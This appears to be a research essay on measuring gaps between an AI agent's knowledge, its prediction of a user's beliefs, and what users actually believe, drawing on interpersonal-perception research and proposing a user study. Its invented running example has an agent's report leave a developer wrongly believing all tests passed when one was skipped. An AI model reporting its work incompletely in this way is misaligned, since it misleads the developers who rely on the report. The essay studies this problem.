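The developer wrongly believes that every test passes. The log shows that one was skipped, and the agent expected the developer to know this. The agent is wrong about the release branch, and the developer now shares its mistake. The mismatch over the old format is harmless. The agent expected the developer to be unsure about it, but the developer had already tried it.

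A study that compared only the developer's view with the facts would give the tests and the branch the same score, 0.95, although they need different remedies.

A perception gap can bring a user closer to the truth, as in the example of the customers' files, where the developer is surer than the agent had grounds to be and happens to be right. The agent's 0.60 was still not necessarily a mistake. When S is a probability, system error means little for a single statement and has to be measured across many, as calibration is.

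The perception gap also splits into a part the system predicted and a part it did not:

U − S = (P − S) + (U − P)

The agent predicted the whole gap of 0.30 for the customers' files, but only 0.10 of the 0.95 gap for the tests. If deception is defined by intention, the predicted part of the gap is the relevant one, although an agent can predict a false belief without wanting it.

### Laing's couples and Kenny's metaperception

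Asking each party what the other thinks, and then checking the answer, is an old idea in psychology. In 1966 R. D. Laing, H. Phillipson and A. R. Lee published the Interpersonal Perception Method, a questionnaire for marriage and family counselling. *Methodological approaches to studying the self in its social context* (Jasper, Moore and colleagues, 2011) describes how it works. Each partner gives their own view of an issue, guesses the other's view, and guesses what the other thinks their view is. The original had 720 questions, 12 on each of 60 issues.

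The method separates disagreements, in which two people know that their views differ, from misunderstandings, in which they don't. For example, a researcher named Whittaker put 19 statements about employment to employers and young job seekers. Employers thought qualifications were unimportant, but the young people thought employers cared about them a great deal. Asking only the young people would have shown what they believed about employers, but not that they were wrong.

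In Laing's terms, S and U are the two parties' own views, and P is one party's guess at the other's. Most of Whittaker's participants struggled with questions about what the other side thought they thought, so a study of users should probably leave those out. Jasper and colleagues also describe coding what people say for what it assumes about the other party, which avoids direct questions altogether. Coding takes much longer than a questionnaire, but it could also work for agents. An agent that mentions "the attempt-2 shim" in a report is assuming that the reader knows about attempt 2, whatever it answers when asked.

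The psychologist David Kenny turned this kind of comparison into a field of measurement. A *metaperception*, a term Kenny (2021) credits to Laing, is a perception of another person's perception. It is usually about oneself, as when Jack guesses what Jill thinks of him. *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception* (Kenny, 2020) also describes a third-party kind, in which Jack guesses what Jill thinks of someone else. An agent's guess at what the developer believes about the tests is closer to the third-party kind, which researchers have studied less.

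*Do People Know How Others View Them?* (Kenny and DePaulo, 1993) reviewed eight studies in which 569 participants rated one another and guessed the ratings they would receive. Because each person had several partners, the review could separate two kinds of accuracy.

| What people had to know | Personality traits | Liking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How others see them in general | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| How a particular person sees them, compared with others | 0.13 | 0.18 |

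The figures are average correlations between people's guesses and the actual ratings. People had a fair idea of their general reputation but little idea of which individuals liked them or thought them clever. They seemed to assume that others saw them as they saw themselves. How they saw themselves correlated at 0.87 with how they thought others saw them.

People can accurately guess what impression they make without paying any attention to the other person. Socially anxious people tended to expect to make a poor impression, and in the two studies where this could be checked, they tended to make one. Kenny and DePaulo point out that these people could be right just by sticking to their expectations.

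Similarly, if most developers believe most of what they read, an agent that always predicts 90% belief will do well on average without being able to tell which developer has misunderstood. To test whether an agent can tell, a study needs several users for each report and several reports for each user. It also has to check whether P follows what the user believes or merely copies S, which would amount to the agent assuming that everyone shares its view.

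### Which quantities have researchers measured?

The table places the main experiments on text, voice, robots and avatars in this scheme.

| Experiment | Measured | Who the reader was | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steyvers and colleagues, confidence in answers | F, S, U | People | P |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, checking a web agent | F, U | People | S, P |
| Xu and colleagues, CTXGAP | S, a stand-in for U | A language model | P, human readers |
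| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, reports on real sessions | S, a stand-in for U | A language model | P, human readers |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, deceptive dialogue | F, a stand-in for U | A language model | P, and S as distinct from F |
| Zhang, role-play | What a character can perceive, and the model's answer about it | Nobody, since the character is fictional | U |
| Pon-Barry and Shieber, certainty in speech | S, U | People listening to people | P, an artificial speaker |
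| Wang and colleagues, a robot's field of view | S, U | People | P |
| Dragan and Srinivasa, legible movement | S, P, U | People | Predictions for particular observers |
| Salehi and colleagues, a virtual child's face | The intended emotion, U | People | P |

P is the quantity most often missing. Work on legible movement includes it as the planner's estimate of which goal an observer will infer. But the planner uses the same formula for every observer, so at best its estimates are accurate about observers in general.

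### Can a model tell what a real user thinks?

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest check of models' guesses against real users. Each of its 1,058 participants, recruited online, chatted with one of 20 language models about two everyday tasks they chose. During the chats, participants noted why they had sent a message or how they felt about a reply. The model never received these notes.

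GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then tried to infer these notes from the conversation. Another model scored each guess from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real note, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap. The average was 2.93 for users' reasons and 2.54 for their reactions. Gemini scored highest on reactions at 2.87, followed by Claude at 2.40 and GPT-5.4 at 2.36.

Some mistakes came from reading too much into the user's next message. One user asked for a quick meal to prepare before the gym, got an answer, and then wrote that they had no microwave. GPT-5.4 inferred that part of the answer had disappointed them, but in their note the user praised it as "very detailed and organized". Another user asked for a three-day workout plan, received a long reply that included nutrition advice, and then asked for a diet. Gemini inferred that the user was satisfied, but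 in their note the user complained about the advice they hadn't asked for.

These scores do not measure P as defined above. The model making the guess usually hadn't written the reply. It also saw the user's next message where there was one, which should have made the task easier. An agent doesn't have that message when it writes a report. And the notes mostly recorded whether people liked a reply, not what they took it to mean. For example, the developer who believes that all the tests pass would have noted a very favourable reaction.

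An earlier study, *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models* (Liu, Yen and colleagues, 2023), tested GPT-4's predictions of how people would receive a message. GPT-4 wrote messages for eight situations, such as haggling over a vase or speaking to the press after a plane crash. It then played the audience and chose the better message from each pair. The researchers compared its choices with 12,180 ratings from 652 people in the United Kingdom.

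Choosing at random would agree with people half the time. GPT-4's agreement ranged from 41% to 78% and was above 60% in five of the eight situations. Both situations below 50% concerned dating. In the haggling scene, agreement was 53%, but it rose to 69% without the messages that followed the advice to offer the seller publicity on social media in return for a discount. People disliked that idea more than GPT-4 predicted.

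GPT-4 is long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. A more lasting limitation is that the study compared GPT-4 with a crowd's average rating. This tests what Kenny calls general accuracy, so the study couldn't show whether a model can predict how one particular recipient will respond.

Neither study had an agent predict what its own user would believe about some fact and then asked that user. This comparison would measure P and U directly, but no published study seems to have made it.

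### Models that stand in for people

A language model can inexpensively answer thousands of questions about a report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used one explicitly to avoid a study with human readers. But a model may interpret the same text differently than a person would.

Xu and colleagues checked whether their result depended on a particular model. Two models, HY4-preview and DeepSeek, each wrote questions about the same facts, and both models answered both sets. The gap between the reports and the full record was 34.5 to 40.0 points in all four combinations, so it is unlikely to come from the peculiarities of one model. The test doesn't show that people would have the same gap, because two language models may share tendencies that people don't have.

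A mixed design, in which people answer only a sample of the questions, would keep most of the savings. Researchers would compare the people's answers with the model's on each one. They can correct for consistent differences, but if the differences are unpredictable, the model can't replace the people.

Models also judge whether the log supports a claim, and they can accept far too many unsupported claims. In a failed claim checker that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reported, the model accepted 37 (59%) of the 63 claims for which a person found no support, and 29 (81%) of the 36 that the person considered supported.

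Such a judge also hides differences between agents. Suppose the log supports 90% of one agent's claims and 50% of another's. At these acceptance rates, the judge would accept 78.4% of the better agent's claims and 69.6% of the worse one's, shrinking a difference of 40 points to about 9. The rates come from a small sample, and other judges may have quite different ones.

A judge that is right on average can still be unreliable on single answers. When Xu and colleagues reworded the reference answers for 300 questions, the grades changed for 18.3% of the answers from reports and 11.7% of those from the full record, but the overall gap moved by only one point. Scores like these can therefore be used to compare two kinds of report over hundreds of questions, but they are too unreliable for a supervisor to use in deciding whether a particular report is safe to rely on.

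### Questions that change the answer

People are the better source on their own beliefs, but asking about those beliefs can change them. A developer who hears "Did the agent skip any tests?" will start to wonder whether it did. Similarly, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people who know they will have to write down their thoughts may form sharper or more extreme ones.

It is hard to infer users' beliefs from their messages alone because users leave out most of their reactions. A model rated how fully users' next messages covered their private reactions to the previous reply at 2.00 on a scale from 1 to 5. The notes recording those reactions contained 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, and the messages contained 450.

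A better solution is to save specific questions for last. The developer first decides whether to merge the code, then describes the state of the work in their own words, and only then rates specific statements about it, some true and some false. This order keeps the statements from hinting at what to look for before the developer has made the decision and written the description. The method works only once per person, because someone who has been asked about skipped tests will look for them the next time.

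The agent needs the same care, because predicting the user's beliefs before it writes its report may change what it writes. Researchers should therefore ask for the prediction from an isolated copy of the agent, made after the report is finished. Coding the report's assumptions is also useful, because a direct question can prompt new reasoning.

### Guesses and the choice of facts

A user may know something without having learned it from the system. For example, a developer who has never opened the report could guess that the agent edited the parser, since that was the task. CTXGAP's filter for such questions removed only two and kept those that the task description partly answered. Zhang's twin scenes protect better against this problem because guesses cancel out.

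Predictions also need a baseline. The simplest is to assume that the user believes exactly what the agent believes, so that P equals S. The error of that assumption is U − S, which is the perception gap. An agent's predictions are therefore useful only if its perspective errors are smaller, on average, than the perception gaps. Ignoring signs, the perspective errors in the invented example average (0.85 + 0.70) / 4 = 0.39, which is larger than the average perception gap of (0.95 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.31.

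In *ThoughtTrace*, 72.2% of users' reactions were plain approval, so the baseline for predicting reactions is a model that predicts approval every time. Such a model would get the type of reaction right in most cases but never detect an unhappy user.

Finally, the measured size of a gap depends on which facts are tested. Someone could make an agent look terrible by asking for file names, or excellent by asking whether it finished. Two models judged which CTXGAP questions mattered to a supervisor, and they agreed on 86.6% of the questions that both labelled, but the people who will make the decision are better placed to choose the facts. They should choose before seeing any reports, so that they can't favour facts that a report includes or omits.

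Facts taken from the log also can't reveal what the system got wrong, only what it failed to convey. In the pizza order, for instance, the agent's record included the item that was missing from the cart.

### A study for a text, voice or robot team

The following design measures all four quantities for each statement. The numbers are a starting point, and a pilot would show whether they suffice.

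1. Prepare 24 recorded episodes in 12 pairs. The two episodes in a pair differ in one fact that should affect the user's decision, such as whether a test passed or the agent skipped it. Otherwise the system runs as usual and writes, speaks or moves as it normally would.
2. Before anyone sees the system's output, have people who make such decisions choose 12 statements for each pair, some true and some false. Establish the facts without relying on the system.
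3. Take S from the logs and the model's confidence. Take P from an isolated copy that has everything the system had, including whatever it knew about this user.
4. Recruit 60 users. Each goes through four episodes in the normal interface, never both from the same pair, so that ten people experience each episode. They make the decision, describe the situation freely, and then rate how sure they are of each statement.
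5. Add one group that receives only the task description, to measure guessing, and another that makes the decisions but answers no questions. If the users who answer questions start to decide differently from this second group in later episodes, the questions have changed what they notice.

This yields 60 × 4 × 12 = 2,880 ratings. Because they come from 60 people and 24 episodes, the ratings are not independent, and the analysis has to account for that.

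The quantities look different in each medium.

| Quantity | Text agent | Voice assistant | Robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | Someone reruns the tests | Someone checks the clinic's calendar | Someone notes where each object is |
| S | Execution log and model confidence | The backend's booking record | Objects the camera has detected |
| P | A copy predicts what the developer believes | A copy predicts what the caller believes | The planner's estimate of what the person expects |
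| U | The developer's ratings after the merge decision | The caller's ratings after hanging up | The person's ratings before the robot moves |

A voice team should also save the audio that the device played before any interruption. If a robot team's software doesn't estimate what people expect, the team should record P as missing and not substitute the designers' guess. The team can still measure the perception gap, and the users' ratings would provide the data to build such an estimate.

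The same set-up can test whether it helps to give the system a record of what the user has seen, such as "the user's screen shows only the names of changed files". The system could receive this record in half of the episodes. If the perspective errors shrink but the perception gaps stay the same, the system has become more accurate about what users have missed but still isn't giving them that information.
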